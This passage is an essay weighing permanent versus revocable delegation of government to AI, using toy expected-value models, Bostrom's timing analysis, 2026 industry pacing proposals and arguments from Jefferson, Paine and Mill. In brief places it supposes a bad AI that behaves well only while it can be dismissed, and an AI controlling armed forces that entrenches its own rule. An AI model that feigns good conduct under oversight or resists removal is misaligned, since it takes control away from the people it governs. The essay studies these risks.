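Human governments might start a nuclear war or fail to stop an engineered pandemic while voters are still deciding. A rival country might also delegate to AI first. If its economy and army became much stronger as a result, voters who had waited in order to keep their choices might lose them anyway.

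People might also misuse the control they keep. A fanatical group could impose its values on everyone and then set up safeguards to stop anyone from ever changing them. An obedient AI police force would help the group stay in power, because it would no longer depend on officers who might refuse orders. Such a regime could be as hard to escape as permanent AI rule, and worse to live under.

One reply is that nobody yet knows whether giving up human control permanently would be acceptable, so people should put off the decision for as long as they can. That is sensible if they can put it off, but it will do little to reassure someone who expects human rule to end in disaster within a century.

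Most of these costs come from going without capable AI, or from letting the wrong people control it, rather than from being able to dismiss an AI government. Researchers seeking a cure for Alzheimer's may need AI, laboratories and clinical trials, but they don't need an AI to command the army.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has argued against delay, objects to using option value to justify it. The argument he objects to is that AI will change the world irreversibly and people are still learning about it, so a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an excellent future, rather than a mediocre one, by two percentage points. Barnett answers that all actions are irreversible in a sense, and that large changes tend to be harder to reverse than small ones. The argument therefore seems to support delaying large changes in general, which would have meant delaying the Industrial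 Revolution and much moral progress.

A defender of delay can reply that people in the eighteenth century probably couldn't have used anything they learned by waiting. If they could have, some caution might have been wise, even though industrialisation went well overall. This reply seems right, since waiting was worthwhile in the referendum only because people learned the truth in time to act on it. Barnett's objection is good against a general preference for delay, but not against a calculation that specifies what people will learn.

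Whether a gain of two percentage points is worth a ten-year delay depends on whose interests count. Suppose the excellent future would last *T* years, and a mediocre one would be about as good as the present. The delay then gains an expected 0.02 × *T* years of the excellent future and loses 10, so it is worthwhile if *T* is more than 500. The result is different for people alive today. At the current rate, about 620 million of them, or 7.5% of the world's population, would die during the delay. If the excellent future would have saved them, a gain of two percentage points for the survivors doesn't make up for their deaths.

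### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette some writers use. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will kill them if it isn't treated, and a more skilful surgeon may become available if they wait.

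His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it. With it, they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

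which is true if *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the risk would have to be below one third.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances. The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

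*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if this is negative. The formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits are in the middle of each column, because people gain little by waiting when research is slow and soon get most of the benefit when it is fast. Under the formula, people should also launch while the risk is still high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch once it is down to about 19%.

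Assuming that 2.5% of people die each year makes short delays look too harmful. That rate follows from a life expectancy of 40 years and a constant death rate, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the lower death rate lengthens the best wait from about eight months to about 11 years. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter than 11 years, since today's population would die faster as it aged.

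In Bostrom's model, people who discount the future generally wait longer, unless they expect life after the launch to be much better, in which case impatience can make them launch sooner. Bostrom also calculates that a breakthrough against ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence could justify a much longer delay, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

Bostrom's most useful refinement is that, in many of his scenarios, people should build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before the system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly, and he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year and slower progress after that.

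Bostrom also includes safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk of causing catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk will usually fail, but one with a 20% risk will usually pass, so the tests are better at catching terrible systems than at certifying safe ones. They still help because people can launch earlier after passes and later after failures. He notes that the tests' value depends on whether decision-makers act on the results.

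Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy. According to a note at the start of the forum version, he had planned to analyse existential risk from an impersonal perspective too, but set it aside. In the discussion of the paper, a commenter who is apparently Bostrom writes that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. Someone who cares as much about future generations as about existing people would accept far less risk.

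The paper is also about when to deploy superintelligence, not about whether people should be able to dismiss it afterwards. The heart patient can't keep a way back, because nobody can undo bypass surgery, but a country might be able to start AI rule without making it permanent.

### The cost in the example

Let *D* be the loss from delay beyond the 2 that the example already includes. Waiting and learning is worth 6 − *D*, and permanent delegation is still worth 4. Waiting had a real option value of 2, so it is the worse choice if *D* is above 2.

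Some losses are easy to count twice. If the +10 for good AI rule already includes the lives it would save each period, those lives can't also be part of *D*. But *D* can include losses that carry over, such as a war during the wait that leaves the country poorer in the second period.

A modest chance of disaster is enough. Suppose that, with probability *z*, human rule causes a disaster during the wait that AI rule would have prevented, and that the second period is then worth −10 whatever people do. Waiting is worth

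6(1 − *z*) − 10*z* = 6 − 16*z*

which falls to 4 when *z* is one eighth. A voter who sees a 15% chance of such a disaster should prefer permanent AI rule to waiting.

They should prefer a revocable trial to both. A trial starts at once, so the country doesn't bear *D*, and it is still worth 4 more than permanent delegation. If *D* is 3, waiting is worth 3, permanent delegation 4 and the trial 8. A trial is also better if a rival might delegate first, because the country can match the rival with an AI that voters can dismiss.

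The harms of delay can count against the exit if they return when people use it. Suppose wars and epidemics are just as likely in the second period, so self-government loses *D* then too. People who dismiss a bad AI would bear that loss, so the trial's lead falls to 4 − 0.4*D*. The lead disappears when *D* reaches 10, because self-government is then as bad as a bad AI and nobody would want to return to it. Someone who thinks human government is that bad has a consistent case for a permanent handover.

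People also have to pay to keep the exit working. They might have human inspectors assess a tenth of all tax returns, keep a police college open and practise taking over for a week every year. A perfect exit is worth keeping if it costs less than 4 in total. If the trial has a 0.5 chance of revealing the truth, removal has a 0.5 chance of working and there is a 0.5 chance that people still want to leave a bad AI, the exit is worth only 0.5. Making removal certain would then add 0.5. If people were sure to learn the truth and to want a bad AI gone, the same improvement would add 2. Training officials is therefore worth more in a country where people can also recognise a bad government and still want to be rid of it.

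### Promises that people could break

The best argument for permanence is that people who can dismiss an AI may be unable to make credible promises through it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977. A government may benefit from promising low taxes on new factories, but it is tempted to raise those taxes once the factories exist. Companies expect this and don't build, though they would if the government couldn't raise the taxes later.

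An AI government that voters could remove might have trouble convincing others that its long-term commitments would last. A neighbouring country might agree to disarm if it trusted the AI to keep the peace for fifty years, but not if the next referendum could put a nationalist in charge. Lenders might want higher interest on a forty-year loan for the same reason. Keeping the option to remove the AI could then prevent a disarmament agreement and raise borrowing costs, even if voters never used it.

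Suppose that complete trust from lenders and neighbours is worth *M* to the country, and that the country loses a share of *M* equal to the chance that people will dismiss the AI. In a trial with a perfect exit, that chance is 0.4. Permanent delegation is then worth 4 + *M* and the trial is worth 8 + 0.6*M*, so permanence is better only if *M* is above 10, the amount the exit saves when AI rule turns out to be bad.

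A weak exit doesn't make permanence more attractive in this model. If people would manage to leave a bad AI only one time in eight, the exit prevents only an eighth as much harm. But outsiders would also expect a dismissal only an eighth as often, and would trust the AI more. The two effects cancel, so *M* still has to be above 10. They would not cancel if outsiders wrongly thought that the exit worked well, or if the public was likely to dismiss good AIs.

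A country can also make many promises believable without making its government permanent. New governments normally inherit their predecessors' debts and treaties, and dismissing an AI needn't cancel either. Neighbours who fear an attack can ask for inspections and the destruction of missiles. Many countries have made their promises about inflation more believable by giving independent central banks control of interest rates, although legislators could take that control back. The argument for permanence works only for valuable promises that nobody would believe under any of these arrangements. A defender of permanence should be able to name one, and there may be some, particularly about war.

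A promise that nobody can break also binds people to a bad AI. The AI might pay every lender on time and keep every treaty while treating its citizens terribly, and foreign governments would have little reason to object.

### Preparing to regulate

Much of the work of keeping options open is preparation. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but quickly build the ability to regulate it well later. They want to preserve a democratic government's choice of how to regulate AI. This differs from the power to dismiss an AI government, but it requires many of the same skills.

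They start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
- People are deeply uncertain about what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how society should respond.
- A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
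- Governments need years to build the institutions for this, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The last assumption matters most for the exit, because a country that discovers during a crisis that it needs people who understand AI can't train them in a month.

Many of the proposed measures would give governments better information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report sensitive details privately to a government office, and auditors would later check whether the companies had followed those policies. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. Governments would test advanced models themselves, support independent testers and share findings with allies.

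Other measures would help governments act on what they learn. Governments would pay enough to hire AI experts, and could keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. They would help companies protect their models from theft, because a government can't control how people use a model once a foreign power has copied it. The US Congress would not cancel state AI laws before deciding what should replace them.

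Winter and Bullock also want rules that regulators can update. A California bill from 2024, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, but an agency could have changed it much faster.

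They answer four objections. The first is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of the new powers would be mild. The second is that flexible rules weaken democratic control. They accept the tension but think an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic and undemocratic action in an emergency. The third is that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself. Because of this risk, they leave broader emergency powers off their list and suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. The fourth is that private regulators could do the job. They reply that somebody would have to license those regulators and deal with companies that ignore them.

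Bullock (2026) concedes in a shorter article that supporters of strict regulation will think the strategy doesn't go far enough, and that libertarians may distrust a promise not to use new powers too early. One reader replied that a recent Supreme Court ruling had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which would make it hard to build an expert staff there. This is a serious problem because the strategy depends on competent agencies.

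Winter and Bullock also say that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort on this. They think a policy with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would still be worth its cost. That depends on how much it achieves in the other 5% of cases. A programme that costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working is worthwhile only if success is worth more than $20 billion. With stakes as large as they describe, many programmes would pass this test, but no option is worth an unlimited amount.

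The example supports their emphasis on preparing early. Over ten periods, an immediate trial with the weak exit above is worth 24.5. If the country spends the first period building a perfect exit, learns nothing during it and then runs a one-period trial, it gets 2 + 8 × 6 = 50, minus the cost of delay, *D*. Waiting a whole period to prepare is therefore worthwhile unless *D* is above 25.5. Few countries could build a perfect exit, but a much weaker one might still be worth some delay.

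### Sixty days, or never

In November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies proposed ways to slow down or limit AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation based on five principles, including outside testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (using AI models to build better ones). A company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei opposes a complete pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

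Anthropic will itself try a 14-day wait, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

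Several critics think these waits are too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays would be short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent evidence. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei himself has said could greatly reduce the risk.

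Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver ought to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small.

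The timing of the wait is better than its length, because it begins once the new model exists, when Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive. What people learn during the wait could also affect the decision to proceed, because Amodei would let the government block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. If the government lacked that power, a company could discover something alarming during the 60 days and still proceed.

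OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future to have it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

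Constantin points out that the statement doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Landymore finds it comical that the head of OpenAI worries about the speed of AI as though nobody could do anything about it. Altman and Brockman answer that careful companies will fall behind without shared rules, and they say OpenAI has already put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing some training.

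Their commitment is stricter than the example's original figures justify. If people had to choose between permanent AI rule, worth 4, and no AI rule, worth 0, they should accept permanent rule. To refuse it, they would have to expect to lose more than 15 per period under bad AI rule, instead of 10, or value self-government for its own sake. Either view is reasonable. But the commitment rules out only superintelligence that takes control away from people, so it allows a trial they can end.

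### When to use an exit, and when to give it up

An exit that people would never use, whatever they learned, has a cost and no benefit. An exit that they haven't needed so far may still be useful, because the threat of dismissal may be what makes the AI behave. Suppose the exit costs 0.5 per period and saves 10 when people use it successfully. Leaving aside deterrence, it is worth keeping as long as the chance of successful use in the next period is above 5%.

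Good conduct could eventually bring the chance that the AI is bad below that. If a bad AI takes 20 years on average to show its faults, 14 faultless years would lower the chance from 40% to about 25%, and about 51 would lower it to 5%. But these figures don't apply to a bad AI that behaves well only because people can dismiss it. Before letting the exit lapse, people would need evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's conduct, such as the results of a reliable inspection of its goals.

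Winter and Bullock describe two cases in which their strategy should end. If AI progress stalls and transformative systems are clearly not coming, most of the preparations become redundant. If such systems are imminent and serious dangers are appearing, preparation is no longer enough and governments may have to regulate. Many situations fall between these two cases, and another reader of Bullock's article thought deciding when to act would be the harder problem.

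People may also keep putting the decision off. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to go into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. He worries that people would keep postponing superintelligence until a short pause became a permanent ban. Citizens who were dissatisfied with an AI government could also keep postponing its dismissal, since every year there would be some reason to avoid the disruption. A fixed term would help. If the AI's authority ended after ten years unless voters renewed it, they would have to decide, and officials would know when they needed to be ready to take over.

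## Whose discovery is it, and whose option is lost?

If an AI government's authority lapses every ten years, each new group of voters gets a say in renewing it. Under the permanent amendment, one electorate decides once, including for the people who voted no and everyone born later. Paul's proposal is about a person making a choice about their own life, so the same person makes the discovery and lives with the result. In the referendum, most of the loss would fall on people other than those who make the discovery.

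### Choosing for other people

One of Paul's examples is parents deciding whether to give their deaf child a cochlear implant, a device that provides a form of hearing. *Choosing to be changed* reports an objection by another philosopher, Shupe, that parents who ask how much they would value the discovery are asking the wrong question, because what matters most is what the implant will be like for the child. Shupe thinks the objection doesn't apply to most of Paul's other examples, since the chooser is the person mainly affected. But it does apply to the referendum, because each voter helps to decide for millions of others.

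People may accept a loss in return for a discovery, but that doesn't entitle them to impose the loss on others. If a million people were each mildly curious about how a particular innocent man would cope with prison, their curiosity might add up to a lot, but it would give them no reason to lock him up. People who vote to hand control to AI are less callous than this, because they would live under AI rule too. But sharing the loss still doesn't entitle them to impose it on people who haven't agreed to it.

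A majority that imposes AI rule on voters who refuse it also overrides a choice that Paul considers as rational and authentic as accepting it.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people should be free in their own concerns, but that nobody ought to be "free to do as he likes in acting for another". He was thinking of husbands and fathers who treated the affairs of their wives and children as their own.

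Democratic majorities decide many things for minorities, including taxes and wars. In a 1790 letter, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison asked what entitles them to do so. He thought this right came from an agreement that people make for convenience, and that a society could require more than a bare majority if it wished. Losing voters have a good reason to accept such an agreement when they might win next time. The amendment removes that chance, so 51% of the vote would be a weak basis for it. Requiring 80% would be better, but the other 20% would still lose permanently.

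Even a unanimous vote might not justify handing control to AI permanently. Mill discusses contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, which the law refuses to enforce. We usually leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but someone who sells themselves gives up all later use of it. "It is not freedom," he wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." AI rule needn't resemble slavery, and Mill accepts that people constantly have to agree to limits on their freedom. But he doubts that any agreement, except about money, should be irrevocable.

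An elected government has a weaker claim to make the choice than voters in a referendum do, because voters lend it power for only a few years. A company's claim is weaker still. If tax offices and police forces came to depend on one company's system, the company could bring about something close to permanent AI rule without a vote. Its customers can accept risks only for themselves, and a founder's wish to see what happens gives the public no reason to agree.

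### Exploring together

Voters could reply that exploration can be a shared aim. Governments fund space probes with taxes, including taxes from people who have no interest in space, and few people think this violates anyone's freedom.

A majority's curiosity can justify a modest tax for a space programme. Taxpayers with no interest in space lose only a little money, astronauts volunteer for the danger, and legislators can stop the funding. The United States, for example, stopped landing people on the Moon after 1972. A referendum to hand control to AI would put every citizen at risk, with no plan for taking control back.

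New constitutions are a closer comparison, since they apply to everyone and nobody knows exactly how they will work. But people usually adopt them for peace, independence or fairer government, and seldom to find out what they are like. Constitutions also tend to include a way to change them. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban with another amendment in 1933. Tremmel (2019) points out in *Whose constitution?* that the repealed text is still in the document. Prohibition applied even to people who had opposed it, but they could campaign against it, and they eventually won.

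So the reply works for a revocable trial. People who voted against the trial would have to put up with it for a while, as they do with governments they dislike.

### People born afterwards

Someone born thirty years after the vote will learn what life under AI rule is like only in the way that all children learn what their own country is like. They will have no earlier life to compare it with, so it won't be a discovery for them.

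For these people, self-government would be the unknown. If curiosity is a good reason to choose a new way of life, it is a good reason for them to try self-government, but permanent AI rule prevents them from trying it. An electorate that votes yes out of curiosity therefore denies its grandchildren the kind of choice it made.

The lost option also grows with the number of people who come later. In the original example there was one later period, and the exit was worth 4. If there are *T* later periods, a country that dismisses a bad AI after a trial avoids a loss of 10 in each of them:

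forfeited option = 0.4 × 10 × *T* = 4*T*

People discover what AI rule is like only once, when it replaces self-government. Let *R* be the value of that discovery to them, and assume, in favour of permanent rule, that a trial would provide none of it. Permanent rule is then better than a trial only if *R* exceeds 4*T*. With 20 later periods (*T* = 20), *R* would have to exceed 80, which is eight times the value of one period of good AI rule.

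Discounting reduces the loss. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, the forfeited option is never worth more than 36, however long AI rule lasts. Counting people for less just because they live later is controversial, but a better reason to discount is that the country might not exist in a thousand years. A doubtful exit also reduces the loss. With the weak exit from the original example, which was worth only 0.5, the loss is 0.5*T*.

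On the other hand, 4*T* holds only if a good AI stays good. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each period that it turns bad or that people come to want something it won't provide. After seven periods, an AI that began well would have a less than 50% chance of still suiting the people it governs. Fisher and Hanemann allow for something similar in their lake example, where later generations may turn out to value the lake highly after it is too late to save it.

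Later people also gain if AI rule is good, but this benefit doesn't favor permanence. They get 10 per period whether the handover is permanent from the start or voters keep a good AI after a trial.

The answer works better against people who want to ban AI rule forever. Permanent AI rule gives later people an expected 2 per period more than never having AI rule. A ban that nobody could repeal would also take away a choice that would be worth 6 per period to them if they could first learn the truth. But a ban is probably easier to undo than AI rule, because people living under a ban still control the police and the army.

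### Can one generation bind the next?

People also inherit borders, languages, motorways and extinctions without being asked. If that is acceptable, it may seem odd to object to one more irreversible choice.

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), Jefferson started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but do not own it outright. He argued that a man's rights over his land end when he dies, so he can't burden the next occupant with his debts. Jefferson thought the same was true of a whole generation.

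He then calculated how long a generation's decisions should last. Using a French table of deaths, he found that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law are gone, and enforcing it is "an act of force and not of right". People live longer now, and if everyone lived to 81 and the population was steady, his method would give 30 years.

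Jefferson argued that letting later generations repeal a law is not as good as giving it an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can all prevent a repeal that most people want. His argument supports giving an AI government a fixed term as well as keeping a power to dismiss it, neither of which the permanent amendment provides.

Madison worried that a constitution with an expiry date would encourage factions and might leave a country with no government for a time. He also thought the living owe something for the improvements they inherit. A debt incurred to repel an invader, for example, may fairly pass to descendants who would otherwise have suffered under a conqueror. His test was whether the burdens passed on exceed the benefits.

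Madison seems right that inheriting a choice isn't unjust in itself. But permanent AI rule does badly on his test. A successful trial that people could end would pass on the same good government, so permanence adds a burden without a benefit, unless it secures something a removable AI cannot, such as a disarmament treaty. Most inherited choices also leave people able to respond, for example by building a railway beside an ugly motorway. People under a permanent AI couldn't vote it out if they disliked how it taxed or policed them.

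Tremmel suggests a compromise between Jefferson and Madison, in which a constitution stays in force but a commission reviews it at fixed intervals. A country could review its AI government in the same way without risking a period without one, as long as people could act on the commission's findings.

Madison also argued that people who don't object to established laws tacitly accept them. Paine, in *The Rights of Man* (1791), explains why this is true only of laws that people can change. An old law stays in force because nobody has repealed it, and leaving it alone "passes for consent". If people can't repeal a law, the fact that it remains in force isn't evidence that they accept it.

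Paine was attacking Edmund Burke, who had defended hereditary monarchy in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). Burke cited the Parliament that had accepted William and Mary as monarchs a century earlier and promised that its members' descendants would obey forever. Paine agreed that Parliament could settle the matter for its own time, but called governing beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". He also held that a whole nation has a right to do what it chooses. On his view, then, a nation could adopt AI rule for itself but could not bind its descendants to it.

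Paine's ridicule worked partly because dead legislators can't enforce anything. He wrote that a power no human could ever alter must be "more than human", and he meant this to sound absurd. An AI that commanded the army might be able to enforce its founders' wishes for centuries.

Before the handover, an opponent of the amendment could quote Burke as well as Paine. Burke describes the state as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, and calls the living "temporary possessors and life-renters" who must not destroy the society they inherited and leave their successors "a ruin instead of an habitation". He would not let them dissolve the state for "speculations of a contingent improvement", and makes an exception only for extreme necessity, which curiosity is far from being. After two hundred years of AI rule, however, his respect for inherited institutions would count in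 favor of keeping the AI.

Modern defenders of binding constitutions have a different argument. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can be reconciled with rules that limit what later people may consent to. His answer, as Kis (2009) describes it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that a crowd can't decide anything until it has a procedure for deciding, so founders who make the procedure hard to change help later generations act together. This is a good argument for fixed election rules, but the permanent amendment would leave later people with no procedure at all for deciding on taxes, policing and defence.

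Other defenders compare a constitution to the ropes that tied Ulysses to his mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that later majorities who disagree with the founders are not out of their minds the way Ulysses would have been. He adds that Ulysses's crew only followed orders, while judges who enforce a constitution must use their own judgment.

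Kis replies that people can have good reason to entrust decisions to a body that is more likely to get them right, as long as they keep it under adequate control. An AI might well decide better than a parliament, but Kis also requires that citizens rule their officials "in the final analysis", which they could not do with an AI they can't dismiss. Ulysses is a better model for a curious voter, because the ropes let him hear the song he wanted to hear and still sail home.

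Laws that nobody can repeal have a long history. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2009), Jon Elster quotes Spinoza, who cites the Book of Daniel on Persian laws that even the king could not undo. The biblical story counts against such laws, since King Darius signs one and then has to throw Daniel to the lions against his will.

Tremmel reports that the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 735 past and present constitutions. None was entirely unchangeable, but 28% contained clauses that nobody could lawfully amend, most often about the system of government. Libya's 1951 constitution had such a clause protecting the monarchy, which army officers overthrew in 1969. People have often escaped these clauses by force, which would be much harder if the AI controlled the armed forces.

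### Experiments in living

Mill wanted people to try "different experiments of living" and thought that practice should show what each way of life is worth, which may seem to support the curious voter. According to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015), he saw much to recommend private property but was also open to experiments with other economic arrangements.

In *On Liberty*, however, Mill defends experiments in living only when people try them at their own risk and without injuring others. He also wants many experiments at once, so that people can learn from one another. Permanent AI rule over a whole country would be a single experiment that included everyone, so there would be nobody left for comparison.

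People also need to be free to stop an experiment in living. Mill says that when someone voluntarily stays in a situation, others can presume it suits them, but that they can no longer presume this once the person has sold themselves into slavery and can't leave. An experiment in living therefore produces better evidence when the people in it can leave.

Mill might have opposed even good AI rule. He imagined automatons that built houses, fought battles and tried court cases, and thought exchanging human beings for them would be a considerable loss. His reason was that people develop their judgment only by using it. A supporter of AI rule could reply that most people spend very little time on politics and would still make plenty of choices about their own lives. That seems fair as a defence of AI rule, but it doesn't help the case for making it permanent.

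### One region at a time

A country could follow Mill's advice by letting some communities delegate while the rest watch. Suppose that one region containing a tenth of the population votes for AI rule, and that everyone learns the truth from its experience. If the region's choice is permanent, its own people expect 4 over two periods, while everyone else expects 6. The national average is

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.8

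compared with 4 if the whole country delegated permanently. The volunteers do worse than their neighbours, who can act on what the volunteers find out.

If the region can end its experiment, its people expect 8 and the national average rises to 6.2. A revocable trial across the whole country would raise everybody's expectation to 8, but only if the exit were certain to work. The exit is more likely to work in a single region, because the rest of the country still has tax inspectors and police commanders to lend to the region. If the exit failed, only a tenth of the population would be stuck.

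Outsiders would learn about AI rule second-hand, so if Paul is right they still would not know what it is like. But they would at least have witnesses, and anyone who wanted to find out first-hand could move to the region. Curious voters could do so without taking away anybody else's vote, so they would have little reason to impose AI rule on the whole country.

Mill wanted the national government to collect the results of local trials and "enable each experimentalist to benefit by the experiments of others". In a trial of AI rule, the government would have to publish the region's budgets, arrests and complaints, even when they were embarrassing.

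Children in the region would not have volunteered. They would keep part of the option as long as they could move somewhere self-governing, though they might have to leave family and friends to do so. The region should at least teach them how people elsewhere govern themselves, and let them leave. Jefferson's argument applies within the region too, so a fixed term would be better there than a permanent handover.

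This arrangement fails when AI rule in one place restricts what people elsewhere can choose. Mill held that no locality has a moral right to manage itself so badly that its poverty spreads to its neighbours. A region run by AI could affect its neighbours even if it was run well. Its low costs might attract companies until other regions had to copy it, or its AI might control a power grid that they all depend on.

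Let *j* be the chance that the AI ends up governing the other regions too, whatever their people have learned. Take outsiders who think AI rule has only a 0.4 chance of being good. If they learn the truth and remain free to choose, they expect 4 in each later period, but if the AI takes over regardless, they expect −2. The region's experiment is therefore worth

4(1 − *j*) − 2*j* = 4 − 6*j*

to them in each later period. If they had no other way to learn, they would keep self-government and get 0, so the experiment benefits them unless *j* is above two thirds. If they had an even chance of learning the truth anyway, they would expect 2 without the experiment, and the limit falls to one third.

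These limits are high because knowledge is so valuable in the example. But a region that exposes its neighbours to a one-in-three chance of losing their self-government is experimenting at their risk too, and they should have a say in whether it goes ahead.

The experiments that teach the most may also be the most dangerous to others. An AI that only collects a region's taxes threatens hardly anyone, but people would learn little from it about living under an AI that commands an army. If a region within a country runs the experiment, the army can remain national and under human command. But no higher authority can require countries to keep their armies under human command, and if one great power put an AI in charge of its forces, its rivals might feel they had to do the same.
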